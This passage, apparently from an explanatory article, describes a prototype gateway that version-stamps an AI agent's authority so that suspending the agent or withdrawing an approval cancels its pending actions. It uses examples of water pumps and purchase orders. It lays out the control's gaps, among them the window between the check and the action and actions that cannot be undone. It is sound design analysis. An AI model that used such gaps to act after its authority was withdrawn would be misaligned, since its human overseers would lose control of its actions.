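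Another limitation is that the prototype uses a single version number for the agent's whole authority, so a change to one part cancels every pending approval, including unrelated ones. If the utility stopped the agent from emailing contractors, for instance, the operator would have to approve the evening's pump schedule again. Separate numbers for separate kinds of action would avoid this, but Shajari hasn't built them.

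The opposite problem arises when the reason for one approval no longer holds but the agent's general authority stays the same. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer approves an $8,000 order, then changes her mind. The limit is still $10,000, so the version doesn't change. For such cases, Shajari proposes a second number, which the prototype also lacks. The utility could simply let the officer cancel an individual approval, as long as the gateway checks for cancellations.

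Even when the gateway checks everything, a small gap remains between the check and the action. The gateway might confirm the version at 17:50:00, the utility might suspend the agent at 17:50:01, and the command might still reach the pump at 17:50:02. To close the gap, the system that carries out the action has to check the version and act in one indivisible step. A database can often do this, but an outside broker or an old pump controller may not be able to. Changing the version number also can't cancel an order that a broker has irrevocably accepted.

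If the pump has already been running for 20 minutes when the utility suspends the agent, the gateway can no longer reject the command that started it. Stopping the pump suddenly could damage the pipe, and letting the run finish could overfill the reservoir if the utility suspended the agent because of a bad sensor. The person who suspends the agent should therefore have to choose between finishing the run, slowing the pump gradually and cutting the power, and the same screen should show the current reservoir level from a second sensor.
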